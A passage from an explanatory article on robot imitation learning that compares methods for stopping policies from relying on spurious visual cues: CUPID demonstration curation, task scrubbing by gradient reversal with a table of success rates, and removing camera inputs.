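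Agia tested the method on a real arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The arm could pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on it, but had to pull it vertically if another book was on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each movement appeared more often with a different background colour. The tests always used a white background, the colour associated with horizontal pulls. The original policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, which made that book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts.

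CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Training on the curated data raised success to 84%, an improvement of about 3.2 standard errors. A competing method, which trained classifiers to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, appeared to mistakenly attribute failures to the stacked book. The background was white in every test, so it couldn't distinguish successes from failures, and the evidence that it mattered was in the training data.

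CUPID can work even when the changed factor is invisible. In another task, the arm had to move a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. The arm slid the bin in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up first in the rest. For the tests, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. After curation, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. CUPID could use the failures to count against the sliding demonstrations without any information about the weight change.

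However, this works only if the problem occurs during testing. If nobody had tried the unbalanced bin, the policy would have produced no failures to trace. The data must also contain a better alternative. If every horizontal pull in the demonstrations had been in front of a white background, removing some of them couldn't have broken the link between the motion and the background.

The output ranks demonstrations but doesn't name a cause. Someone still has to look through the low-scoring ones for what they have in common, and Agia leaves automatic explanations to future work. To check a suspected cause, a researcher can recreate the failure and change only that factor. Once the cause is known, the repair may be as simple as recording a third object from both cameras, as Xing and colleagues did.

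### Discouraging visual shortcuts without naming the cue

Task scrubbing tries to prevent visual shortcuts without identifying the particular cue. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss of its added task classifier, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where w sets the strength of the method. When the training signal passes back from the classifier to the image-processing layers, the algorithm reverses its sign, so those layers learn to increase the loss that the classifier learns to reduce.

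The earlier results from Gerigk and colleagues covered swapped viewpoints. The table shows success rates for cases where, in training, the task had matched either a background colour or the combination of a cup's colour and a blue towel.

| Test | Model | Swapped cues: without → with scrubbing | Original cues: without → with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, background | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 98% → 95% |
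| simulated, background | SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 0% → 45% | 95% → 50% |
| simulated, background | π0 | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
| simulated, background | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| real robot, cup and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 100% → 97.5% |
| real robot, cup and towel | SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 0% → 100% | 100% → 97.5% |

Success with swapped cues rose for every model, but with the original cues it fell by about 40 points or more for two of them. The real-robot results come from one training run per model. Neither scrubbed policy took the shortcut in its 40 attempts with swapped cues, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

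Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training, even in policies that now followed the instruction. Finding a nuisance in a network's representation therefore doesn't prove that the network acts on it.

A network's attention to its images is also an unreliable sign of whether it relies on a spurious correlation. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized that attention directly, the instruction came to dominate their measure of what influences the action, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of attempts with swapped viewpoints.

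### Removing an input

The surest way to prevent a shortcut is to remove the input it uses. Lee and colleagues' five-variable policies never received colour, so they couldn't respond to it, but they also couldn't follow an instruction to stack the red block. Gerigk and colleagues warn that permanently removing an input removes information that other tasks may need.

The problem is worse for cameras, because one camera supplies many features. Removing a wrist camera eliminates any shortcut based on the background in its images, but the robot also loses its close view of the object it is about to grasp. Some systems compromise by ignoring the wrist camera only while the gripper is closed. This preserves the close view during the approach, but the background can still mislead the policy during that time.
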